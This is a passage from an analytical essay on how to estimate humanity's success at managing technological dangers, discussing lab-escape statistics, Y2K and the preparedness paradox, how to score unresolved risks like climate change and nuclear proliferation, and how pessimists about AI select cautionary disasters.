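Thirteen of Blacksell and colleagues' 16 escapes happened by the end of 2016, and only five of those are on Manheim and Lewis's list, which has 57 events from 2000 onwards. The formula therefore gives 57 × 13 / 5, or about 148 events. This is only an illustration, because the two teams were looking for somewhat different things, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. But the five shared cases were all well-publicised escapes of SARS or foot-and-mouth disease, and if both teams mostly found the famous cases, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Formulas of this kind also can't count accidents that were hidden from everyone.

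Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. That is more than twice the total Blacksell and colleagues found, although the newer study covers only three more years. The higher count probably comes more from differences in search methods and definitions than from infections in those extra years.

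Counting accidents instead of infected people can reverse the ranking of countries. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released bacteria that infected 10,528 people. *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues, 2025) attributes 89% of all infections since 1974 to China, mostly because of Lanzhou, but counts only 19 separate incidents in China, against 162 in the US.

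A more accurate count of laboratory accidents would need more countries to require reporting, as Canada does. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries do. An American executive order of May 2025 called for public reporting of certain risky experiments, but that would mainly show how many are conducted rather than how often they lead to accidents.

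Lists of laboratory accidents can also include ones that never happened. In 1995 a mosquito-borne disease infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched a sample in a local laboratory, so many investigators blamed an escape, and Dhawan and colleagues (2026) treat the outbreak as one. But nearly the same virus reappeared between 2000 and 2003 without any obvious link to a laboratory, and some of the investigators reconsidered.

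### COVID-19

The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. WHO's expert group considers spread from animals the best-supported explanation, but says it can't exclude a laboratory accident because it did not get all the information it requested. Investigators found traces of the virus at a Wuhan market, including around stalls that sold wildlife, but infected shoppers or traders could have left them there. Wuhan also has laboratories that study related viruses. Nobody has identified an animal that passed the virus to people or produced direct evidence of a laboratory escape.

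Dhawan and colleagues compared COVID-19 with a list of warning signs, such as unusual symptoms and slow official announcements, taken from seven outbreaks that they attribute to laboratories. They stress that a match does not establish the origin. They also chose only laboratory outbreaks and did not check how often the same signs accompany natural ones, which governments hide too, as China did in the early months of SARS. Barbara Geddes described the same weakness in research on countries.

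WHO estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. If the virus came from a laboratory, that one accident killed far more people than all the others combined. If it came from animals, the count of accidents doesn't change. Adding a fraction of the deaths would make the total wrong in either case, so it is better to give two totals, one for each possible origin.

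### Few accidents, or few reports

Laboratories handle dangerous germs every day, usually without incident. Lists of accidents leave out this work, and nobody publishes papers about days when nothing went wrong. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* reports that many experts consider the risk of escape low, especially where governments have strong rules and enforce them.

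The best figures support the optimists up to a point. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013), American laboratories working with the most tightly regulated germs reported 639 possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Those led to 11 infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. In 2010 about 10,600 people had approval to work with these germs. If that number held for all seven years, there was one reported infection for roughly every 6,800 years of approved work.

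Balbontin and colleagues found that 96% of the 781 people exposed in Canadian laboratories between 2016 and 2022 did not become infected, and that the laboratories rated 84% of their own accidents as minor or negligible. But 80% of the 70 leaks that Dhawan and colleagues (2026) collected from the past 120 years caused infections in the community. Accidents that hurt people outside the laboratory are much more likely to become known, so anyone who took those 70 leaks as typical would badly overestimate how often a leak spreads.

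A fair accident rate needs a denominator that covers the same laboratories and years as the accidents. Laboratory-years, the total years that all the laboratories operated, would be reasonable, but hours of work would be better. The figures should also separate accidents with the most dangerous germs from those with germs that cause mild illnesses such as an upset stomach. Nobody can yet calculate such a rate for the whole world. Merler and colleagues counted 1,362 American laboratories at the second-highest safety level in 2008, but could say only that there were several thousand worldwide.

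A record with no accidents leaves some uncertainty about the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, use a standard rule for events that have not happened. If the yearly chance of an accident in one laboratory is p, the chance of seeing none in n laboratory-years is about e^(−np). That falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the data can rule out only p above roughly 3/n. A thousand laboratory-years without an accident would still be compatible with a risk of 0.3% a year in each laboratory. The rule also assumes that someone would have reported any accident, and Lipsitch and Inglesby say that under-reporting is normal.

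A low risk at each laboratory can also add up to a high overall risk. Suppose each laboratory has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic, and 3,000 laboratories operate for 50 years. That is 150,000 laboratory-years, so the expected number of pandemics is 1.5 and the chance of at least one is about 78%. The 1 in 100,000 figure is invented, but a risk that small would be nearly impossible to measure from existing records, and almost every laboratory would have a clean record up to the first pandemic.

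## The millennium bug and the problem of crediting prevention

Hidden laboratory accidents make people look better at managing danger than they are, but successful prevention can make them look worse, because a disaster that never happens leaves little proof that it was coming. The best-known example is the millennium bug, or Y2K (for "year 2000"), a fault in how computers stored dates. Some people consider it a disaster that programmers averted, while others call it a false alarm that wasted hundreds of billions of dollars.

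### The fault and the repair

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce storage space by writing years with two digits, so 1965 became 65. To find the age of someone born that year, a program subtracted 65 from the last two digits of the current year. In 1999 that gave 99 − 65 = 34, but in 2000 it would give 00 − 65 = −65. Programs that sorted records by date or checked whether something had expired could also go wrong.

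Some computer systems went wrong years before 2000. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Martyn Thomas (2017) mentions a 104-year-old American who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992 because she was born in "88". He also told Columbia Engineering about a British shop, which he thought was Marks & Spencer, that received tinned meat in the late 1980s with a use-by date of 01/00. Its software read this as January 1900 and rejected the meat. The shop reordered, and the software rejected the replacement too.

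Programmers had two main ways to repair old software. They could expand every date to four-digit years, which meant changing every program and file that used it. Or they could add a rule that made the program treat 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The rule was cheaper but only postponed the problem. Many companies bought new systems instead.

Nobody knows what all this cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending at about $100 billion, but also cites estimates of up to $225 billion for the US and $320–500 billion for the world. Thomas gives $300–500 billion worldwide and admits that the evidence for this range is poor. Some of the money bought computers that companies would soon have needed anyway.

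### Faults before and after the date

Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's Y2K work internationally, lists many faults that engineers found in time. In 1998 staff at a Swedish nuclear plant set the reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and the reactor shut down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. When Chrysler tested the date change at one of its factories, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. About 10% of Visa's card machines couldn't handle cards that expired after 1999.

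These are the memorable finds, and Thomas heard about some of them second-hand. A test by the food company Kraft is more useful because it includes the total number of devices checked. Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers, of which about 83 used dates and about three had faults. That is a failure rate of 0.4%, but Kraft said it would have to stop any process it couldn't monitor.

Hundreds of faults appeared in January 2000, nearly all of them minor. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a film that was apparently 100 years overdue. A botched Y2K repair stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

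A program used by nine British hospitals did more harm. From January 2000 it miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Nobody corrected it until May, after a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. The hospitals had told the mothers of four of these babies that their risk was low.

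### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is the tendency of successful prevention to make the danger seem never to have been real. In *The last word on Y2K*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2000) illustrates it with a fable about the German town of Hamelin. A rumour spreads that the year 1000 will bring rats to the public buildings, and people have already seen some in the town hall's basement. The town hires rat preventers at great expense. No rats come, and the city fathers complain that they spent so much to stop rats that didn't exist.

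The preventers may have saved the town. But they could say so just as confidently if no rats had ever been on their way.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the millennium bug was serious. If it was, a country that repaired its systems had a 90% chance of a quiet New Year, and a country that did nothing had a 20% chance. If it wasn't, both were certain to have a quiet New Year. A quiet New Year should then lower the probability that the bug was serious from 50% to 47% if it happened in the country that made repairs, and to 17% if it happened in the country that did nothing. Places that did little therefore provide better evidence of whether the bug was serious.

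### Quiggin's case that most of the money was wasted

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) looks at places that prepared late or did little. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern Europe mostly ignored the problem, as did many schools and small firms in richer countries. A British taskforce advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some countries. Yet none of these places had serious trouble.

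This is strong evidence because many people who thought the repairs essential had predicted otherwise. Even the Senate Special Committee, which judged America's spending necessary, called the calm abroad "somewhat surprising". Quiggin had published his doubts in September 1999, so they weren't just hindsight.

Quiggin also points out that many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their software was already handling the new dates. The consulting firm Gartner had expected 35% of failures to come in 1999, which would mean about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures.

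That inference is better at ruling out a catastrophe than a handful of serious failures. If the world could expect an average of N independent critical failures, with 35% of them in 1999, the chance of seeing none that year was e^(−0.35N). That is about 35% for N = 3 but less than 0.1% for N = 20. Many large organisations had also finished their repairs by then, so their quiet year is little evidence of what would have happened without them.

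Quiggin wanted people to repair the few systems that had to run without interruption and to "fix on failure" elsewhere, which means waiting for a fault to appear and then correcting it. He thinks managers rejected this because anyone who argued for waiting would get little credit if it went well and might be sued if it didn't, whereas a manager who overspent could always say that the repairs had worked.

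Quiggin cites the fear of lawsuits to help explain why the panic was confined to English-speaking countries, but the spending extended beyond them. Some analysts believed Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the US, and Sweden topped an index of spending in 50 countries.

### Why the low spenders had so little trouble

Other people's repairs may have protected them. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with backing from the United Nations and the World Bank, reports that automated tools eventually cut the cost of repairing a line of business software from $1–2 in 1996 to a few cents. Suppliers had also corrected products they sold everywhere, and multinational companies had repaired the systems in their foreign branches.

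Quiggin answers that if the danger lay in vast numbers of separate devices that each needed checking, work done in America could not have helped Italy much. He adds that if waiting for others worked so well, Australia should have waited too. He may be right about Australia, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to pay for the tools.

Another possibility is that the low spenders depended less on computers. Quiggin calls this absurd for a country like Italy, and adds that less advanced countries should have had more of the old software that caused the problem. Italy is a worse example than he suggests, though, because it hadn't done so little. Figures that Thomas reproduces from the Cooperation Center put its spending at $97 per telephone line, half the American figure of $195. (The Center used telephone lines as a rough substitute for the number of computer systems,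 which nobody had counted.)

Bulgaria fits Quiggin's argument better. The Center's index puts Bulgaria at $2 and Sweden at $318, a 159-fold difference. If Bulgarians made their repairs late and paid a thirtieth of the early price, the gap would still be fivefold. Bulgaria may have had a fifth as many computers per telephone line as Sweden, or Bulgarians may have left a lot of software unrepaired and had no problems.

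Finally, low spenders may have had many faults and fixed them quickly. According to the Senate committee, many organisations abroad turned their clocks back, worked by hand or kept extra staff on duty. The lack of official reports is weak evidence that faults were rare, since 32 governments, including Britain's and Germany's, reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. In surveys before 1 January 2000, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, but the public had heard about almost none of these faults.

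Quiggin argues from those surveys that if firms could correct faults before anyone noticed, they could have waited for the faults to appear. This is convincing for a small shop, where a wrong date on a receipt does no harm, but it fails for the hospitals' screening program, because "fix on failure" only works when somebody can see the failure.

The explanations could all be partly true, but they predict different things:

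| Why low spenders had little trouble | What investigators should find if it is the main reason |
|---|---|
| Other people had repaired their software | Users of standard products did well, but organisations with unrepaired programs of their own had many faults |
| They depended less on computers | Unrepaired programs failed often, but few important services relied on them |
| They fixed faults afterwards | Repair logs and overtime rose sharply in January 2000 |
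| The danger was small | Unrepaired programs ran well even in organisations that relied on them heavily |

The best test of what the repairs prevented would have been to keep unrepaired copies of a random sample of programs, run them with the clock set forward, and estimate the cost of each failure. Engineers ran many tests like this, but they didn't choose the systems at random, and people mostly retold the dramatic results. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on the problem, but the government's final account of the effort was 17 pages long and did not try to compare costs with benefits. Quiggin wrote in *Y2K*, 25 years after the event, that there was almost no serious research and that hardly anyone has changed their mind. For the ozone treaty, researchers have at least simulated in detail what would have happened without it.

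### When checking was worth the money

Let k be the cost of checking a system, p the chance that it has a fault, and h the harm done if it fails without warning. If the repair itself costs the same before or after the failure, checking first is worthwhile when

k < ph

In late 1998, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts, to fail. If checking a chip costs $50, then at a 2% failure rate the check is worthwhile when a failure would do more than $2,500 of harm. By the last months of 1999, testing had lowered the estimate to 0.001%, which raised that threshold to $5 million. The same check could be sensible in 1998 and a waste of money a year later, and engineers knew this only because they had done so much testing.

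Much of the spending could therefore have been both reasonable and unnecessary. Quiggin replies that the evidence was good enough by early 1999 for people to stop, but they kept going. That seems fair for the embedded chips, though less so for payroll and banking software, which used dates constantly.

Thomas and Quiggin agree more than their conclusions suggest. Thomas concedes that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat somewhat, and that some suppliers refused to certify equipment that had never contained a clock. When engineers objected to Quiggin's anniversary post, he agreed that large organisations had needed to repair critical systems. His complaint came from sitting on the board of a government body that mostly wrote reports, where the official advice included checking the microwave ovens. They mainly disagree about how many systems were like the hospitals' program rather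 than the microwaves.

### Why calm proves so little

The same problem arises with any danger that people may have prevented. The table shows the four possible combinations, with an example of each from Y2K:

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **People acted** | Nothing happens, because prevention worked (Visa's card machines) | Nothing happens, and people wasted their money (office microwaves) |
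| **People did not act** | Harm follows (the hospitals' program) | Nothing happens (a shop till that ignored the date) |

Three of the four cells look the same afterwards. The fourth can too, if people are lucky. If the danger is like the asteroid in Grace Kind's argument about fatal neglect, nobody survives to see the outcome. Telling the cells apart takes evidence about what would have happened without the action, such as Visa's tests of its card machines.

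An embedded systems programmer who read Quiggin's post complained that journalists find fault whether or not people prepare and whatever happens. When nothing goes wrong, he said, they accuse people who prepared of wasting money and call those who didn't "lucky but stupid". Quiggin agreed.

### Success or false alarm

The Cooperation Center counted Y2K as a success. Its final report includes the lesson "Technology can be managed", which the Center considered perhaps the most reassuring thing about the episode. The psychologist Steven Pinker counts Y2K as a false alarm. *Harvard psychologist*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes him comparing the possibility that AI will annihilate humanity to "the 21st-century version of the Y2K bug", although he adds that not every warning of catastrophe is false. Both find Y2K reassuring, but for incompatible reasons, because they disagree about whether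 the danger was real. Thomas thinks that citing Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings gets the lesson completely wrong.

The choice can matter a lot in a short list. Suppose someone has nine other warnings, of which four were false alarms and five were about real dangers, and that people managed two of the five. Adding Y2K gives:

| Y2K counted as | Success rate for real dangers | Share of warnings that were false alarms |
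|---|---|---|
| A danger that people averted | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| A false alarm | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

An optimist might cite Y2K as a success when arguing from past successes, and as a false alarm when arguing that past fears were overestimated. That optimist would get 50% in both arguments by using the same case twice.

Mistakes of this kind don't cancel out. People often relabel successes as false alarms, but they rarely do this with failures, because a disaster proves that the danger was real. If people managed 40 of 100 real dangers, and everyone now believes that 20 of those 40 were never dangerous, the success rate appears to be 20 out of 80, or 25%, rather than 40%. The preparedness paradox therefore weakens the case of optimists who cite past successes, and someone like Pinker who dismisses old fears may be discarding their own best evidence. The reverse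 error, counting false alarms as successes, inflates the rate.

It is fairest to judge the fears about Y2K separately. Faults in business and government software were real and common, and people repaired most of them before they did much harm, so they are a good example of a problem controlled in time. The predicted collapse of power grids and civilisation was a false alarm. Nobody can say what share of the money was wasted, but the experience of countries that spent little suggests that it was large.

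Even the part of the Y2K effort that counts as a success took place under unusually favourable conditions. Everyone knew the deadline, and a company that repaired its own software got much of the benefit itself. Hardly anyone made money from leaving the fault alone, while consultants and suppliers made a great deal from removing it. The sellers of leaded petrol had the opposite incentive, and so do companies competing to build more powerful AI. Y2K does not meet the rule that there must have been strong incentives to carry on, so it belongs outside the main comparison with AI.

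## How to score dangers that are not yet resolved

Unlike the millennium bug, climate change, the spread of nuclear weapons and growing antibiotic resistance have no date after which everyone can see how they turned out. Scientists warned about all three more than fifty years ago, and all three could still end well or badly. The success rate depends a good deal on how we count these unresolved cases.

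### Patients who are still alive

Medical researchers have the same problem. When a drug trial ends, some patients are still alive, and researchers can't count them as either cures or deaths. Statisticians call these observations censored and use methods called survival analysis to learn from them.

Suppose 100 patients started a treatment two years ago and another 100 started one year ago. In each group, 20 died in the first year, and in the older group 20 more died in the second. The older group's two-year survival rate is 60%. The newer group has 80 surviving patients, who have been followed for only one year.

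If researchers drop those 80, they keep the newer group's deaths but lose its survivors, and the two-year survival rate comes out too low, at 60 of 120, or 50%. If they count the 80 as two-year survivors, the rate is 140 of 200, or 70%. Survival analysis instead counts each patient for as long as researchers have followed them. All 200 were at risk in the first year and 40 died, so 80% survived it. Researchers followed 80 patients through a second year and 20 of them died, so 75% survived that. The correct two-year rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%.

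The same thing happens with any danger that can end in failure at a definite moment but has no point at which it counts as a success. A nuclear war would immediately count as a failure, but nobody can declare the danger over while the weapons exist. Leaving out open cases of this kind makes people look worse at managing danger than they are, because such dangers are then counted only when they end in failure.

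The bias can also go the other way. If people resolve easy dangers within a few decades but hard ones take a century, the resolved cases will be mostly easy ones, and their success rate will be higher than the rate for all dangers.

### Forecasts that come true early

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found a related problem in records of forecasts. Suppose someone asks in 2020 whether an event will happen by 2030. If it happens in 2022, a "yes" can be recorded then, but a "no" can't be recorded until 2030. Anyone who checks the resolved forecasts in 2024 will therefore find too many events that happened.

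Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. When he scored the forecasts before all the deadlines had passed, the forecaster seemed to have underestimated the chances. He then looked at 2,018 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, had deadlines after he collected the data. Including those 35 still raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points.

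His remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the answer is already known. A researcher could apply a similar rule to technological dangers by asking whether each one did large harm within 50 years of the first informed warning. Only warnings from before the end of 1976 would qualify today, so CFCs would narrowly qualify. A danger first warned about in 1990 would be excluded even if it had already ended in disaster. This rule treats both outcomes equally, but it excludes many cases and doesn't count harm that occurs after the 50 years.

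### Climate change

Anyone scoring a danger before it is resolved has to judge how things are going so far, and the score depends on the comparison. People compare the present with what experts forecast, what governments promised, or what would have happened if nobody had acted.

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. Policies at the time were projected to lead to just under 4°C of warming by the end of the century, according to IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large*. The UN Environment Programme now projects 2.8°C. It expects 2.6°C if governments keep all the pledges they have submitted (Associated Press, *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate change*, ABC News, 2026).

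Projected warming has fallen by more than a degree in ten years. Some of that drop comes from changes in UNEP's methods over the decade. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributes a third of that year's 0.3°C improvement to new methods. Progress also seems to have stopped. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) separately estimates 2.7°C of warming under current policies, slightly higher than its figure for 2021–2024, and finds that climate action has stalled for five years.

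Climate policy is failing when scored against the promise. According to the summary of UNEP's 2026 report, reposted by the website Desdemona Despair as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), it is too late to limit warming to 1.5°C without first exceeding that level by more than 0.1°C. The best path still open would require countries to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their new pledges add up to 11–15%.

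Promises are an awkward measure of progress because people can change the standard. The pledged cuts for 2035 fall 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases short of the best path still open, but they would fall 25 billion short of the path in the previous year's report. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the new report, warned that this is not progress. The gap shrank because the old path is no longer possible, and the new one allows warming to peak at 1.7–1.8°C instead of 1.6°C. Scoring governments on whether they meet their pledges also rewards them for promising little. Rogelj adds that the countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than they were heading for anyway.

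The hardest comparison is with what would have happened without action. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and notes that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than experts predicted ten years ago. World emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 but have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 64 billion tonnes instead of 58.4 billion.

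Policy doesn't account for all of that difference. China's building boom, for example, slowed for reasons unrelated to climate policy. Solar panels became very cheap partly because governments had subsidised them for decades and partly because manufacturers kept improving them. Climate policy has probably reduced future warming, but nobody knows by how much.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

In a 1960 campaign debate, John F. Kennedy said there were signs that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). Only five had tested a bomb by then. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes him as president in March 1963, "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also saw a possibility of as many as 25 during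 the 1970s.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the US, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy feared that up to 21 countries would join the original four in little more than a decade, but only five have in 63 years, not counting South Africa, which built six bombs and dismantled them. Judged against that forecast, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is one of the great successes.

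But Kennedy gave his forecast while explaining why he kept seeking a ban on nuclear tests. A reporter had asked him about the years of failed talks, and he qualified his answer with the words "unless we are successful" (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). Someone who warns of a danger to win support for preventing it has a reason to choose a high number, and a higher number makes any later outcome look more like a triumph.

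The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to get them, and members with nuclear weapons promised to pursue disarmament. Most members without nuclear weapons have kept their promise, although North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The nuclear powers have done less well. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but New START, which limited the US and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

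In May 2026 the NPT's members ended their review conference without agreeing on a final document, for the third time in a row (Kimball 2026, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*). The Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, who presided, had produced four drafts. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime" (Arms Control Today, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The last obstacle was apparently an American demand that the document mention Iran's nuclear programme (Arms Control Association 2026, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*).

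Iran is the most likely to become the tenth country with nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that in June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the US then bombed its nuclear sites, and inspectors lost track of the material. Iran isn't known to have built a weapon. Someone who scored limiting the spread of nuclear weapons as a success based on today's count might have to change the score next year.

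It is again uncertain what would have happened without the treaty. American protection and cost both help explain why most weapons programmes ended. Sweden had largely lost interest in a bomb by the mid-1960s, partly because its armed forces wanted the money for other things. When it signed the treaty in 1968, it confirmed a decision it had more or less made already. Crediting the treaty for every country without a bomb overstates its effect, because that count includes Sweden and many countries that never wanted one.

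### Antimicrobial resistance

Bacteria evolve resistance to the drugs people use against them. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about this when he accepted his Nobel Prize in 1945.

The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance Project published the most thorough estimates in *The Lancet* in 2024. It attributed 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to bacterial resistance and associated 4.71 million with it. The first figure is an estimate of how many people with resistant infections would have survived if drugs could have treated their strain, and the second is an estimate of how many would have survived if they had not been infected at all. The project projected that by 2050 the yearly figures would reach 1.91 million and 8.22 million.

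In 2014, a review for the British government led by the economist Jim O'Neill warned that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. The difference between that figure and 1.91 million mostly reflects better forecasting rather than progress against resistance. O'Neill's team had much poorer data, counted deaths differently, and included HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. The same could be true of any danger that seems to have shrunk since people first warned about it, and better forecasting could explain part of the drop in projected warming.

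In September 2024, UN members agreed to reduce annual deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019 to about 4.5 million. Deaths had fallen to 4.71 million in 2021, about half the promised reduction, but probably in part because precautions against COVID-19 also reduced other infections. If deaths rose in a straight line from there to the projected 8.22 million in 2050, they would reach about 5.8 million in 2030. Governments will probably miss the target, but nobody can score the promise until 2030.

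People have achieved more than those totals suggest. Deaths from resistance among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, while they rose by more than 80% among people over 70. Vaccines and cleaner water protected children from infection, though the infections they did catch became harder to treat. So people did badly if the danger is defined as resistance itself, and rather better if it is defined as deaths from resistance. The project also estimated that better care and wider access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, which gives some idea of how much is still undecided.

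Put side by side, the scores look like this:

| | Compared with forecasts | Compared with promises | Compared with no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Better, by about 1°C | Failing | Probably better, by an unknown amount |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Much better | Mostly kept by countries without the bomb, less so by those with it | Probably better, by an unknown amount |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Seems better, mostly because methods changed | Not due until 2030, probably heading for failure | Better for children, unclear overall |

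An optimist can use the first column to make all three look like successes, and a pessimist can use the second to make them look like failures. The third column is the relevant one for judging whether people's efforts work, but it is too vague to support a precise score.

### Ways to count an open case

Whether a danger counts as unresolved depends partly on the standard used. Antibiotic resistance already kills more than a million people a year. Warming has reached about 1.4°C and has damaged coral reefs that won't recover for a very long time, if they ever do. Both have therefore failed the strict standard of timely control, whatever happens next, and are unresolved only by the looser standard of eventual control. The spread of nuclear weapons is unresolved by both standards, since no country that got the bomb after 1963 has used it in war.

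For the cases that remain open, there are several ways to do the arithmetic. Suppose a list has 20 dangers, of which people managed 8 and failed to manage 6, with 6 unresolved:

| Treatment of the six open cases | Success rate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 8 of 14 (57%) | Favours whichever outcome tends to come sooner |
| Count them as failures | 8 of 20 (40%) | Ignores harm that people may still prevent |
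| Count them as successes so far | 14 of 20 (70%) | Ignores harm that may still come |
| Give half credit | 11 of 20 (55%) | Depends on who decides how much credit to give |
| Assume a 1% yearly chance of failure for 50 years | 11.6 of 20 (58%) | Assumes that the risk stays the same |

However the six unresolved cases turn out, the final rate will be between 40% and 70%. Anyone who publishes a single figure should also give that range, because it shows how much the figure depends on how those cases are scored rather than on the evidence.

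Giving part credit, as Erik Hoel does with his "solid Ds" for climate and nuclear weapons, still requires an arbitrary choice. The credit climate policy gets for bringing projected warming down from about 4°C to 2.8°C depends on the target. If the target was 1.5°C, people have covered 1.2 of the 2.5 degrees, or 48%. If it was 2°C, they have covered 60%. Both figures treat each tenth of a degree as equally bad, though those at higher temperatures probably do more damage. Part credit also makes no sense for a danger that either kills everyone or doesn't, because half marks on two such dangers would add up to one full success, even though neither can be half averted.

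### A yearly chance of failure

For a danger that could strike suddenly in any year, such as nuclear war, it is better to estimate the chance of failure per year. If that chance is q and stays constant, the chance of getting through n years is

(1 − q)ⁿ

With a 1% chance a year, the chance of getting through 80 years is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for slightly longer than that. A world that ran a 1% risk every year would have had almost an even chance of producing the same clean record, so the record can't rule that risk out. The table shows how wide a range of risks it leaves open:

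| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of 80 clean years | Chance of failure in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 45% | 39% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 85% |

Dividing failures by years gives 0/80, which implies no risk at all. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule avoids this by, in effect, adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record, which gives 1/82, or 1.2% a year. The rule assumes, before looking at the record, that every yearly risk between 0% and 100% is equally likely. That is much too pessimistic for nuclear war, so 1.2% is probably an overestimate if the clean record is the only evidence. Taking near misses into account raises the estimate again.

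Lehmann mentions assuming a constant yearly risk as a way to evaluate earthquake forecasts without waiting until 2038. The assumption is reasonable for earthquakes because faults in the Earth's crust change slowly. But nuclear risk was surely higher in October 1962 than in 1995. An average over 80 years will be too low for the next decade if the end of New START leads to a new arms race, or too high if governments reach a better agreement.

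The method can also test whether the spread of nuclear weapons has stopped. Six countries, including South Africa, have built them since Kennedy's warning, or about one per decade. No other country has done so since North Korea's first test in 2006. At one per decade, the chance of a 20-year gap is about e⁻², or 14%. The gap is mild evidence that the spread has slowed, but it could easily be luck.

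Climate change and resistance don't fit the method nearly as well, because their damage builds up gradually. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level adds roughly 0.1°C to peak warming, so things can get worse even in a year without a catastrophe.

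## How pessimists choose disasters

Like optimists, people who expect AI to go badly argue from hand-picked cases. They cite Chernobyl, the Titanic, leaded petrol and cigarettes, which are famous because they ended badly. A list of failures is no better than a list of successes for showing how often people manage a danger.

That objection applies only to claims about how often things go wrong. As with successes, a single case can prove that something is possible. People also cite disasters to illustrate a mechanism by which things go wrong. Such a case is relevant if the mechanism is real and AI shares it, even if the case is not typical.

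### The disasters in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that everyone will die if anyone builds an AI far smarter than humans using anything like current methods.

A chapter on denial pairs Chernobyl with the Titanic, and Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes the chapter's conclusion that people "have difficulty believing in the disaster even after it has begun". Both examples are accurate, and they prove that such denial is possible. The Titanic's first lifeboat left less than half full, and managers at Chernobyl insisted for hours that the reactor was intact.

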